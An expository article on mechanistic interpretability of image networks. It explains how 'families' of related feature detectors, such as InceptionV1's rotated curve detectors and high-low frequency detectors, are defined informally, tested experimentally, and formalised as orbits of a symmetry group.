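# Families of neurons and filters that detect variants of one feature: informal and formal definitions

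## The informal idea of a family of features

In the study of image-recognition networks, a family is a set of detectors in one layer that respond to different versions of one pattern, such as a curve in ten orientations or a spot of colour in several hues. The term comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay in which OpenAI researchers proposed to understand a neural network by studying its parts one at a time. Families make this more feasible, because a researcher who understands how one curve detector works mostly understands the other nine. But the essay defines the term in a single loose sentence, and readers need some knowledge of how these networks compute to see what the definition leaves unspecified.

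### What a layer does with a curved edge

A colour photograph is stored as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns this grid into new grids using filters, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, that the network learns in training. The layer slides each filter across the picture. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the number underneath, sums the products and adds a constant b. If x is the list of numbers under the filter and w is the list of weights, the result is w · x + b. A 5 × 5 filter has 75 weights, since it covers three colours, and it fits into a 32 × 32 picture in 28 × 28 positions. The 28 × 28 grid of results is the filter's feature map. A layer with six filters produces six maps, and each filter of the next layer slides over all six at once.

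Many networks then replace every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The number left at each position is the activation, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* glosses as how much a neuron "fired". With the right weights, a filter has a high activation where the clock's rim bends over at the upper left and an activation of zero on the wall, the hands and the rest of the rim. Another filter picks out the upper right. (In practice a good curve detector sits a few layers deep, so the maps under it already mark lines and smaller curves, but the arithmetic is the same.)

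A unit, which most of the literature calls a "neuron", is a filter considered by what it responds to. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one unit can detect a clock on the left or on the right. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) count this among their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who must deal with tens of thousands of shifted copies of each detector in a brain. Sharing weights across positions also means that the members of a family differ in something other than position.

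Nearly all the early evidence about families concerns InceptionV1, the network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. It has around 10,000 units, in layers with names such as conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. Researchers often use feature visualization to see what a unit responds to. They start from random noise and adjust the image step by step to raise the unit's activation. Pixels change only because the change raises the activation, so *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) treats the finished image as evidence of a causal link between what it shows and the unit's activation. For a curve detector, the image fills with curves in the orientation that activates the unit most.

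However, a network need not represent each pattern with a single unit. Suppose a layer has n units, and their activations at some point on the clock's rim are a₁ to aₙ. A direction is a weighted combination of them, v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, and the essay treats a network's features as directions, often single units. This convention of one number per feature has since been questioned. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a later series of interpretability articles, calls its own similar wording confusing because it merges the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. If features can have several dimensions, ten curve detectors might all measure the same feature.

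Other units respond to things with no evident connection. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization shows whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property common to all three. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They make connections much harder to trace, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 relationships.

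The essay explains this by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, layer mixed4c contains a unit that responds to wheels low in its receptive field and car windows above them. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of building another pure car detector. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic units as a roadblock to the original project, which worked unit by unit. Because of superposition, one unit may belong to two families, and a family member that seems to be missing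 may exist as a direction that no single unit matches.

### One sentence, four choices

The glossary describes a family as "a set of features found in one layer" whose members "detect small variations of the same thing". Its only example is the set of curve detectors in different orientations. Neuroscience had some influence on the idea. In their acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on the importance of families of neurons.

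The glossary's wording limits a family to one layer. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) shows that InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, so by that wording they form separate families, even though the network builds the units of mixed3b mainly from those of mixed3a. The detectors also differ between layers. In conv2d2, some respond most to several nested curves of increasing radius, and others to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it. The curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond faintly to curves facing the opposite way, while the ten in mixed3b do not.

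The same clause has an odd consequence for size. Circle detectors occur at many scales, but the small ones are in early layers and the large ones in later layers, so a small circle detector and a large one usually don't count as a family, simply because they are in different layers. Still, one reason to keep the restriction is that rotating the clock face should move activation from one member to another, and a researcher can see this in a single list of activations only if the members share a layer.

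It is also unclear what counts as a "small" variation. Ten curve detectors spread over 360 degrees are 36 degrees apart on average, which one might call small. But opposite curves are 180 degrees apart, and each inhibits the other's detector. So the variation can be small only between neighbours, with a series of small steps linking the whole family. Such a series can lead to almost any feature, though. *Curve Detectors* includes synthetic images in which a sharp angle gradually becomes a smooth arc, yet *Zoom In* expressly excludes detectors of sharp corners from the curve detectors. It is also hard to say whether a reflection is a small change or a large one. InceptionV1 has units for left-facing dog heads and units for right-facing ones, with no series of intermediate units between them.

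Olah and colleagues include many kinds of variation besides orientation, such as hue, reflection, and even the length of a dog's snout or the replacement of a dog by a human. They concede that nobody would traditionally group these last cases with rotation, but they think the phenomenon is essentially the same.

Whether a variation produces a family also depends on whether units in the layer distinguish it, so the images alone don't show which families a network will contain. A curve detector largely ignores colour, so a red clock rim and a blue one excite the same unit. Curve detectors therefore don't form a family by colour, although colour detectors do. InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads for several layers, and then a unit that responds to either.

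The hardest phrase to define is "the same thing". *Zoom In* distinguishes curve detectors from units that use curves to detect something else, such as circles, spirals, S-shapes and hourglasses. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* makes a similar distinction between boundary detectors and a family of fifteen units in mixed3a. These units respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, as where a sharp object stands against a blurred background. Such places are often the edges of objects, and the network uses these units to build its boundary detectors one layer later. But the article doesn't count the units themselves as boundary detectors, because they also fire where the texture changes and no object ends.

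Both of those lines are fairly easy to defend, but unit 406 of mixed4a is harder to classify. It looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with some puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans from an oblique view, and *Curve Detectors* concludes that it is better understood as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The paper describes this as a judgement call and uses the unit to illustrate how subjective interpretation can be. The double curve detectors in the same network, which respond to curves in two different orientations, are also hard to classify. They detect curves, vary in orientation, and help to fill the gaps in orientation between the ten ordinary detectors in mixed3b, but no rotation turns an ordinary detector into one of them. The glossary gives no way to decide whether they belong to the family.

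Later authors have used the vocabulary even more freely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares neurons across language models that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons matched neurons in the other models well above a random baseline. The researchers sorted such neurons by hand into "neuron families", citing the work on vision. Some of the results resemble the original idea, such as neurons that each respond to a particular letter. But the paper also describes a "large family" of neurons in late layers that each raise or lower the probability of a set of words or symbols, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. These neurons do the same type of job, but no obvious change to a text turns one into another, and they are not confined to a single layer.

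*NeurFlow* (2025), which is about vision, sorts the images that each unit responds to into clusters by meaning and groups units whose clusters are similar. A polysemantic unit can therefore belong to several groups. Here "the same thing" means shared content, and the grouping doesn't depend on orderly variation.

### Sorting 1,056 units by hand

The most extensive use of the informal definition is a taxonomy that Olah's team published in 2020. It sorts the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 (conv2d0 to mixed3b) into named groups. The taxonomy grew out of Olah's decision to spend at least a little time on every unit in the network. Like *Zoom In*, it appeared in the Circuits thread of the online journal Distill, a series presented as early-stage exploratory research.

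The first layer is the easiest to sort. Most of its units are either Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle, or detectors of contrast between two colours. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, in an item headed *Distill*, puts their combined share at 85%. Units in the second layer also respond to edges, but depend less on the edge's exact position or on which side is dark. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units detect lines, and the first tiny curve and corner detectors appear, along with a single very small circle detector. Layer mixed3a adds fuller curve detectors, the high-low frequency units and detectors of black-and-white regions, and mixed3b adds detectors of object boundaries, spirals, parted fur and rudimentary heads. Groups commonly contained a dozen units that detected one pattern in different orientations or colours. Some mixed3b units seem to be early steps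 towards detecting an animal's body part, but they still respond to so much else that the team found them hard to describe.

To decide where a unit belonged, the team looked at its feature visualization, the photographs from the data that strongly activated it, the weights that build it from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. Combining these different kinds of evidence matters. For example, one unit in mixed3b correlates best with the label "cat", but inspection showed that it detects whiskers pointing left. Sorting by correlation with labels would have put it with the cat detectors and missed that it has an orientation.

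The team acknowledged that its effort was very uneven. Some units received months of study and whole articles, while others received a few minutes. The groups are ad hoc, and their purpose was to help researchers find their way around. The team suspected that some are "real", but described many others as categories of convenience or as guesses in which it had little confidence. It compared the scheme with Mendeleev's arrangement of the elements and with the classification of species before genetics, both of which proved useful before anyone had a theory to justify them. The comparison is hopeful, since many classifications have proved unproductive, and the team acknowledged that this one might too. It asked whether the families reflect real clusters among features or only a division that suits human readers, and whether a better taxonomy exists. It did not know why features form families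 so often, how far the same families recur in other networks, or whether features in later layers could be grouped in the same way.

The taxonomy is good evidence that people who look closely at these units see families in them, but weaker evidence about where a family ends, because the same people drew the boundaries without a rule.

### What a formal definition has to get right

Any exact definition should admit the ten rotated curve detectors of mixed3b. This rules out the most obvious method, which is to group units that fire together. At any one point on the clock's rim, the edge has one orientation. The detector for that orientation fires, perhaps with a neighbour, while the detector for the opposite orientation is as far from firing as it ever gets. Their activations on the same patch of image would therefore suggest that the two detectors don't belong together. Their relationship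 shows only when the image is changed, as when *Curve Detectors* rotates photographs and records which unit fires instead. The definition has to refer to transformations of the input, or to something that serves the same purpose.

A family of curve detectors should also exclude detectors of circles and spirals that merely use curves. A circle such as a clock face contains curves in every orientation, so curve detectors are usually active around a large circle detector when it fires, and strong weights run from them to it. Neither correlation nor strong weights are therefore enough to place two units in the same family. Olah and colleagues make the general point with detectors of fur texture and dog bodies, which could be highly correlated while being importantly different features. Rotation distinguishes the circle detector from the curve detectors because a rotated circle is the same circle,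 so activation doesn't pass from its detector to another unit as the circle turns. A spiral does change when it turns, but its detector is excluded because rotating a simple arc never produces a spiral.

Real families have gaps, so a definition has to allow for them. The curve detectors of mixed3b leave two wide gaps and some narrower ones in their coverage of the circle. Olah and colleagues report other sets with "holes" where a transformed copy is missing, and they warn that a member may have slightly different weights from the others or respond to some small exception of its own. If a family had to include a perfect copy for every rotation, probably no ordinary trained network would contain one. It is unclear how much imperfection a definition should allow. The glossary sets no minimum, so two curve detectors out of ten would qualify as a family, whereas *Curve Detectors* treats the claim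 that the units together span all orientations as a separate one that needs its own evidence.

A definition that is too tolerant would count every pair of units as a family. *Disentangled representations and measures* (2020), a blog post that offers its own formal definition, points out that for any two filters one can find some set of transformations under which they count as a family. For example, given a curve detector and a dog snout detector, one could define a transformation that replaces each picture of the relevant curve with a picture of a snout. This would move activation from the first unit to the second, just as rotation moves it between two curve detectors. The post therefore proposes considering only transformations that seem "natural", such as a shift of perspective, a change of lighting or the substitution of a child for an adult. This restriction brings back much of the vagueness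 of "the same thing", since someone still has to decide which transformations are natural, and do so before looking for the units they connect.

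## Testing a family: curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

Rotation is the obvious transformation to try for the two most closely studied families, because a curve can face in any direction, and so can a border between fine and smooth texture. Calling these units a family involves several claims that need different evidence. One is that a particular unit detects curves. Another is that several units detect the same kind of curve in different orientations, which could be false even if every one of them responded to something curved. *Zoom In* adds a third, that the ten curve detectors in mixed3b together cover all 360 degrees.

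Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for their account of these ten units, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. None is specific to curves. Several come from visual neuroscience, and the last three depend on reading or setting the network's weights.

| Argument | What the researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimize an image until it excites the unit | A curve causes this unit to fire |
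| Dataset examples | Collect ImageNet photographs that excite the unit | The unit fires for curves in practice |
| Synthetic examples | Draw curves with a chosen orientation, curvature and background | The unit fires only near one orientation |
| Joint tuning | Rotate photographs that excite one unit and record the others | Several units detect rotated versions of one thing |
| Feature implementation | Read the weights that build the unit | The unit computes something curve-like, and other units repeat the computation at another angle |
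| Feature use | Follow the unit's weights into the next layer | Detectors of circles and spirals rely on it |
| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights by hand and compare the results | The proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves |

Olah's team concedes that the seven arguments together don't fully rule out a rare second kind of stimulus that also makes these units fire. The team claims only that curves make the units fire, that each unit prefers its own orientation, and that any other stimulus that makes them fire is either rare or has a weak effect.

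### One unit under the microscope

*Curve Detectors* reports the detailed experiments. Some took a lot of manual work, so Cammarata's team ran those on only one unit, 379, and expected the conclusions to carry over to the other nine. The unit's average value before ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. The team sampled images from the unit's whole activation range, including negative values. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the unit's preferred orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves turned further than that.

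Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, so it might detect clocks. The team checked this with attribution, a method for tracing an activation back to its causes. The unit's value before ReLU is a constant plus a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so each term in the sum is exactly one earlier activation's contribution. When the team turned these contributions back into a picture, it showed the curve of the clock's rim.

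Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the unit. He drew a fixed number from each activation band, so that the rare strong responses were well represented, and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by activation. He had labelled some images that activated the unit as unrelated, but attribution revealed faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge, partly because looking at so many had given him after-images. The article suggests that the unit is better than a person at finding curves in these cases.

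That may well be right, but the attribution picture shows the scene as the previous layer represents it, and many of the important units in that layer are themselves early curve and line detectors. If one of them fires on noise, the picture will contain a curve that isn't in the photograph.

Strong activations are so rare that they barely affect a plain count of cases. The team therefore multiplied each activation x by its frequency p(x) to get that activation level's contribution to the unit's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. The team calls the measure conservative and attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images on which the unit misfires. If neither explanation is right, nearly half the unit's output comes from something other than curves, though the labels leave little doubt that it responds to curves at high activations.

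Photographs don't come with measurements of radius or orientation, so the team also drew its own curves. The best of these simple drawings pushed curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Filling in the shape made as little difference as changing its colour. The units tolerated a wide range of radii, too, and responded partially even to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. (A straight edge can be seen as a curve of infinite radius.)

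This tolerance meant that the units might respond to any shape with roughly the right slant, so the team tested them on angles. A unit responded when either side of the angle lined up with a tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. Rounding the corner raised the response further. The units therefore respond to angles as curve detectors would be expected to respond to imperfect curves.

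In the drawings, changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The team concluded that the units are fragile, and observed the same problem in other families, as early as the edge detectors in the second layer.

Unit 379 could still respond to something else as well. To check, researchers can use feature visualization to generate a batch of images that all excite the unit but differ from one another as much as possible. A unit like the one that fires for cats and cars should yield several kinds of picture. The curve detectors yield only curves, which is strong evidence against a second stimulus that excites them about equally, though the method could miss a weaker one.

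### From one unit to ten

Ten units could each pass these tests without having much to do with one another. Joint tuning tests the relationship between them. The researchers take photographs that make one curve detector fire, rotate them step by step, and record all ten units at every angle. The first unit's activation falls away gradually and the detector for the next orientation takes over. Plotted against the angle, each unit's activation forms a roughly bell-shaped bump, with the next unit's bump starting as the previous one ends. (In the language of group theory, rotating the input approximately permutes the units.)

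This design is strong because the photographs are chosen using only the first unit's responses. They contain incidental texture, colour and clutter, yet the second unit responds to them as soon as they reach the orientation it detects. If it detected some other curved object, there would be little reason to expect it to respond so regularly. A double curve detector should also be recognizable, because its response curve would have two bumps instead of one.

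For the same reason, the test can miss other features that the second unit detects. Suppose that unit detected curves and sometimes car windows. Photographs chosen for the first unit would rarely contain car windows, so the joint tuning plot would look just as good. A researcher could reduce this problem by also taking photographs that excite the second unit and rotating them back to see whether the first one fires. But joint tuning works best as evidence that units share a feature, and single-unit experiments are still needed to show that they detect no others.

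Rotation also tests only one kind of change. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, treat a neuron's classic tuning curves as slices through a landscape with many more dimensions. They studied visual neurons with generated images and found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around the images that excited each neuron most. The bumps in the curve detectors' responses to rotation are also slices of this kind. Two landscapes can match along one slice and differ elsewhere, so the drawings that also vary radius, colour and fill help compare the ten units in other directions.

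Curve detectors share an odd property that is especially good evidence that they belong together. They are slightly excited by small lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect that Cammarata's team calls combing. The team suggests several explanations, including wheel spokes, the marks around a clock face, and a shortcut in how the network builds curve detectors, but does not clearly favour any of them. Whatever the explanation, these lines are not part of what defines a curve, so units that merely happened to respond to curves would have no obvious reason to share this response.

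The ten units could cover every orientation despite the wide gaps between their preferred orientations, because a unit also responds to curves near its preferred orientation. If a unit stops responding when a curve is about 45 degrees off, two neighbours can be almost 90 degrees apart and every curve between them will still excite at least one. Coverage would then be complete but uneven, with weak responses in the middle of each gap.

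A tight arc contains more orientations than a gentle one, so each unit responds to it over a wider range of angles. The gaps should therefore matter most for gentle curves.

Cammarata's team points to the double curve detectors as part of the explanation. This is plausible as an account of how the layer as a whole handles curves, but it changes the claim. It means that ten ordinary detectors plus some units of uncertain membership span the circle. (In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton later found directions tuned to several of the missing orientations, and split a double curve unit mainly into two single-curve directions and a residual double one.)

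The researchers also picked the units by hand. According to Dynamically Typed, one branch of mixed3b contains 30 curve-related features, so the ten come from a larger pool. This only partly weakens the evidence for joint tuning, because a badly chosen unit could have failed the test by not responding when the image reached its angle. The researchers probably weren't trying to exaggerate the coverage either, since they left two large gaps in it. The greater risk is that they missed some members of the family. They chose these ten because they looked like curve detectors, and rotating the images that activate them most strongly could expose a false member but could not reveal an eleventh that had been left out.

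### What the weights add

All the experiments so far test a unit on a sample of images, whereas its weights determine its response to every image. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector, in mixed3a, to each late one, in mixed3b. When both detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve. At every point along this arc, a short piece of curve facing the same way excites the late detector. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. If an early detector is slightly rotated relative to the late one, its positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that it fits better.

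Across late detectors, this pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. In principle, that is stronger evidence that the units detect "the same thing" than any number of tests with rotated photographs. If unit B has unit A's weights rotated by 90 degrees and applies them to early units that are also rotated by 90 degrees, then B must respond to any photograph rotated by 90 degrees exactly as A responds to the upright one, including photographs nobody has tested. However, this holds only if the early units are rotated copies of one another, as are the units in every layer below them, down to the pixels.

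The match in a real network is only approximate. Olah and colleagues illustrate it with four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, which they say they chose for their clean weights and even spacing. The 90-degree spacing also favors a close match, because a square grid maps onto itself when rotated by 90 degrees but not by the angles between most of the ten units. Besides the large, readable weights, there are many small ones whose role the team doesn't understand, and these could still hide an unusual cause of firing.

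Researchers can test their interpretation of a network's weights by setting the weights themselves. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The weights came from an understanding of the algorithm and were not copied from the trained network. The resulting network has around 50,000 parameters. Its edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these combine into the final curve detectors.

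In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-written curve detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that the two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. So the algorithm is sufficient to produce the family's most distinctive behaviour, which a mistaken reading of the weights would probably not have reproduced. But a test on drawn curves can't show what else the trained units respond to. The hand-written units also work less well on varied colours and textures, so the trained circuit must contain something that the simplified one leaves out.

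The next layer uses curve detectors to build detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This also supports the interpretation of the individual units as curve detectors, but it does not show that they form a family, because a later unit could combine ten different shapes just as easily as ten versions of one.

Removing a unit gives more direct evidence of what it contributes. Olah's slides report such an experiment on units that detect animal heads and necks facing left or right. When the researchers removed the right-facing detector, the network misclassified animals facing right. We would expect this result if the members of a family divide the cases between them.

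### High-low frequency detectors

The researchers had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors, so these units help test whether the same methods work for a less intuitive feature. The evidence for the fifteen units in mixed3a is much like the evidence for curve detectors. Feature visualization yields the same contrast of textures every time, even when the researchers try to produce varied images. Photographs that activate the units include sharp objects against blurred backgrounds and the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen.

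To measure the tuning curves, the researchers drew images with a different frequency on each side of a border, and varied the border's orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the fifteen units together cover the full 360 degrees.

The weights of the high-low frequency detectors are even more informative than those of the curve detectors. A high-low frequency detector could get its orientation in at least two ways, either from earlier units that already respond to oriented changes of texture or from a side-by-side arrangement of unoriented detectors of fine and smooth texture. In the weights from conv2d2, the researchers found two groups of earlier units, one for high frequencies and one for low, and they found the same two groups for all the high-low frequency detectors.

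To check that the groups were real, they used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simple patterns. Write W(c, p, k) for the weight from earlier unit c, at position p, to detector k. The method looks for an approximation

W(c, p, k) ≈ h₁(c) · s₁(p, k) + h₂(c) · s₂(p, k),

where h₁ and h₂ are fixed mixtures of earlier units, with no negative entries, and s₁ and s₂ give the spatial layout for each detector. The researchers then tested the two mixtures on drawn textures. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both largely ignored orientation. The layouts s₁ and s₂ were nearly mirror images in sign, so that wherever one mixture excited a detector, the other inhibited it.

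The evidence for high-low frequency detectors comes closer to defining "the same thing" than the evidence for curve detectors does, because all fifteen units combine the same two components in different layouts. There is also less need to show that the earlier units are rotated copies of one another, since the components have little orientation.

One earlier unit might have contradicted this account, because it already responds to spatially structured contrasts of texture. If detector 70 of mixed3a had relied on that structure, its weights from the earlier unit should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle. They formed no such stripe, and the earlier unit contributed mostly as another detector of high frequencies.

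The two ingredients might look so distinct partly because of how people designed the network. InceptionV1 passes the output of conv2d2 through a bottleneck with a small number of channels before mixed3a applies its 3 × 3 filters, and this structure closely resembles the factorization. The researchers raise this possibility and answer it by recovering similar ingredients from other networks, including ones without the bottleneck.

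The way the next layer uses the family complicates the idea of 360-degree coverage. Of the twenty units in mixed3b with the strongest overall connections to high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. These later units often respond similarly whichever side has the fine texture. For example, unit 345 detects vertical boundaries, and a change from fine to smooth across a vertical line excites it about as much as the reverse. Two detectors that face opposite ways respond differently, so they are different members of the family, but they are practically interchangeable for many of the units that depend on them.

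### Other networks and visual cortex

Both kinds of detector recur in other networks. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, image classifiers with quite different architectures, and report finding them in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Combing also recurs in many models, including ones trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. But in 2020 the team called its evidence for recurrence anecdotal, because it had not yet made a systematic comparison. Pictures of a few curve detectors from another network make it likely that the network detects curves, but a joint tuning test would also show how many orientations it covers and how evenly.

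The comparison for high-low frequency detectors goes somewhat further. The researchers found individual detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and report that each network's set covers the full 360 degrees. They also found the high- and low-frequency ingredients in three networks, with the same nearly opposite layouts. For a different kind of training data, they mention candidates for only three orientations, in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, which is too few to establish a complete family.

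As a more unusual test, Olah's team trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. The team put no effort into tuning it, and its accuracy was abysmal. Its mixed3b layer nevertheless developed curve detectors, along with counterparts of several other rotated families from InceptionV1. The design forced the rotated copies to exist but did not require any of them to detect curves, and the team counts the result as a successful prediction.

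Neuroscientists had found cells that respond to curves long before this work. In *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014) note that, according to several studies, neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area in primates, respond to convex and concave parts of a shape's outline. Cammarata's team also points to a macaque V4 neuron for which another group had generated images by a method similar to feature visualization. One of the images that excited it most was a round shape with lines sticking out, which the team takes as weak evidence that combing also occurs in brains.

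Evidence about orientation in people is less direct. After looking at one curve for a while, a person misjudges the next. Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009), in *Orientation tuning of curvature adaptation reveals both curvature-polarity-selective and non-selective mechanisms*, measured how this after-effect depends on the first curve's orientation. They inferred that some mechanisms in human vision distinguish which way a curve bends and others do not. The faint responses of InceptionV1's early curve detectors to opposite curves are a loose parallel. But an after-effect reflects the combined activity of many cells, so unlike joint tuning, it can't show that individual cells are rotated versions of one another.

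High-low frequency detectors are the opposite case, because researchers described them in artificial networks without a known biological model to look for. Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah's team that these detectors might later be found in brains. The 2021 article on these units only speculates that detecting changes in frequency may be common in natural vision. Olah and colleagues wrote that confirming such a prediction would be extremely strong evidence that different visual systems learn the same features.

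## Families as orbits of a symmetry group

When Cammarata's team rotated photographs of curves, activation passed from one detector to the next. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, turns this observation into an exact definition of a family. The definition settles several cases that the glossary left open and predicts how many members a family should have, but it fits some of the families in InceptionV1 rather badly.

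### Transforming the image and the activations

The 16 rotations of a picture by multiples of 22.5 degrees form a group, which is a set of transformations with four properties. Applying any two of the rotations in turn gives another rotation in the set. The rotation by zero degrees changes nothing. Every rotation can be undone by a rotation in the set. When three rotations are applied in sequence, combining the first two beforehand gives the same result as combining the last two. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) uses the same four properties as its axioms.

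A group acts on pictures when each transformation g turns every picture x into a picture gx, and applying two transformations in turn has the same effect as applying their combination. For a rotation, the colour of gx at a point p is the colour of x at the point that g carries to p, so (gx)(p) = x(g⁻¹p), where g⁻¹ is the transformation that undoes g.

Now let f be the part of the network that turns a picture into activations. It is equivariant if

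f(gx) = g f(x)

for every picture and every transformation in the group. On the left, one transforms the picture and then runs the network. On the right, one runs the network and then transforms the activations. The g on the right acts on a list of activations, so it needs its own definition, and it need not look anything like a rotation. In a convolutional layer, for example, shifting the picture shifts every feature map by the same amount, apart from effects at the edges. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the activations, so that f(gx) = f(x).

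For the curve detectors in mixed3b, f(x) is a list of ten activations at one point of the image. The transformation g rotates the image around that point, and it acts on the list by moving each activation to the unit whose orientation differs by the same angle. Olah and colleagues use the group Z₁₀, ten rotations in steps of 36 degrees, and claim that the network satisfies the equation at least approximately. The even steps are an idealization, since the real detectors are unevenly spaced.

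To write the exact version of a family, choose one detector as a reference and label every other unit by the transformation h that turns the reference into it. The units u_h form a family if

u_h(gx) = u_{g⁻¹h}(x).

Suppose the reference detector has an activation of 5 on some photograph. Rotating the photograph by 90 degrees should then give the detector labelled "90 degrees" an activation of 5. The inverse appears because each unit now has the activation that the unit g behind it had before the rotation. Transforming the input therefore only permutes the units' activations.

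The equation also gives a precise sense in which understanding one member means understanding them all. Setting g = h gives u_h(hx) = u_e(x), where e is the transformation that changes nothing. Replacing x by h⁻¹x then gives u_h(x) = u_e(h⁻¹x), so each unit u_h responds to a picture exactly as the reference detector u_e responds to that picture transformed by h⁻¹. In *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, Kundu and Kondor (2025) build such families by comparing a single template with transformed copies of the input. They also prove that, under mild conditions and apart from a degenerate term, every linear map that satisfies the equation arises from a single template.

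No single curve detector is equivariant under rotation. If a curve rotates until the detector's activation drops to zero, that value doesn't show the curve's new orientation. Cohen and Welling had already pointed out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of feature maps is equivariant although the individual maps are not.

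### Counting the members

The orbit of a feature is the set of features produced by applying every transformation in the group to it. Under the exact definition, a family is an orbit with one unit for each feature in it. Applying the 16 rotations to a curve detector gives 16 different detectors, but applying them to a line detector gives only eight, because a line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line. The transformations that leave a feature unchanged form its stabiliser, which for the line detector consists of the rotations by 0 and 180 degrees.

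In general, the size of the orbit equals the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser. If h turns the reference detector into another member, then applying any transformation from the stabiliser before h gives the same member. Each member therefore corresponds to a batch of transformations as large as the stabiliser, and these batches divide up the whole group. *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) gives the matching definition for activations. A list with one entry per batch, whose entries the group permutes, is a quotient representation. If the stabiliser contains only e, there is one entry per transformation, and the list is a regular representation.

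A hatch texture detector responds to crossed lines, so turning it by 90 degrees leaves it unchanged. Its stabiliser contains four of the 16 rotations, and its orbit contains four detectors. A circle detector is unchanged by all 16 rotations, so it forms a family of one. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) gives the same counts for designing a network with 16 rotations, with eight channels for lines and four for crosses. Giving crosses all 16 channels would produce four copies of each response.

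Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both orientation and hue. With 16 orientations and 8 positions on the colour wheel, there are 16 × 8 = 128 combined transformations. If a detector has purple on the left and green on the right, rotating it by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, and so does turning both hues by 180 degrees on the colour wheel. Doing both restores the original detector, so its stabiliser has two members, and the 128 combinations give only 64 distinct units. Olah and colleagues lay these units out on a chart that covers all 360 degrees of orientation but only 180 degrees of hue. With these steps, the chart would have 16 × 4 = 64 places, and moving off the bottom leads back to the top, shifted by 180 degrees of orientation.

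The table gives the counts for each detector under both groups. A "colour spot" is a unit that responds to one hue surrounded by its opposite.

| Detector | 16 rotations | 16 rotations and 8 hues |
|---|---|---|
| Curve, ignoring colour | 16 ÷ 1 = 16 | 128 ÷ 8 = 16 |
| Line, ignoring colour | 16 ÷ 2 = 8 | 128 ÷ 16 = 8 |
| Hatch texture, ignoring colour | 16 ÷ 4 = 4 | 128 ÷ 32 = 4 |
| Circle, ignoring colour | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 | 128 ÷ 128 = 1 |
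| Colour spot | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 | 128 ÷ 16 = 8 |
| Colour contrast | 16 ÷ 1 = 16 | 128 ÷ 2 = 64 |

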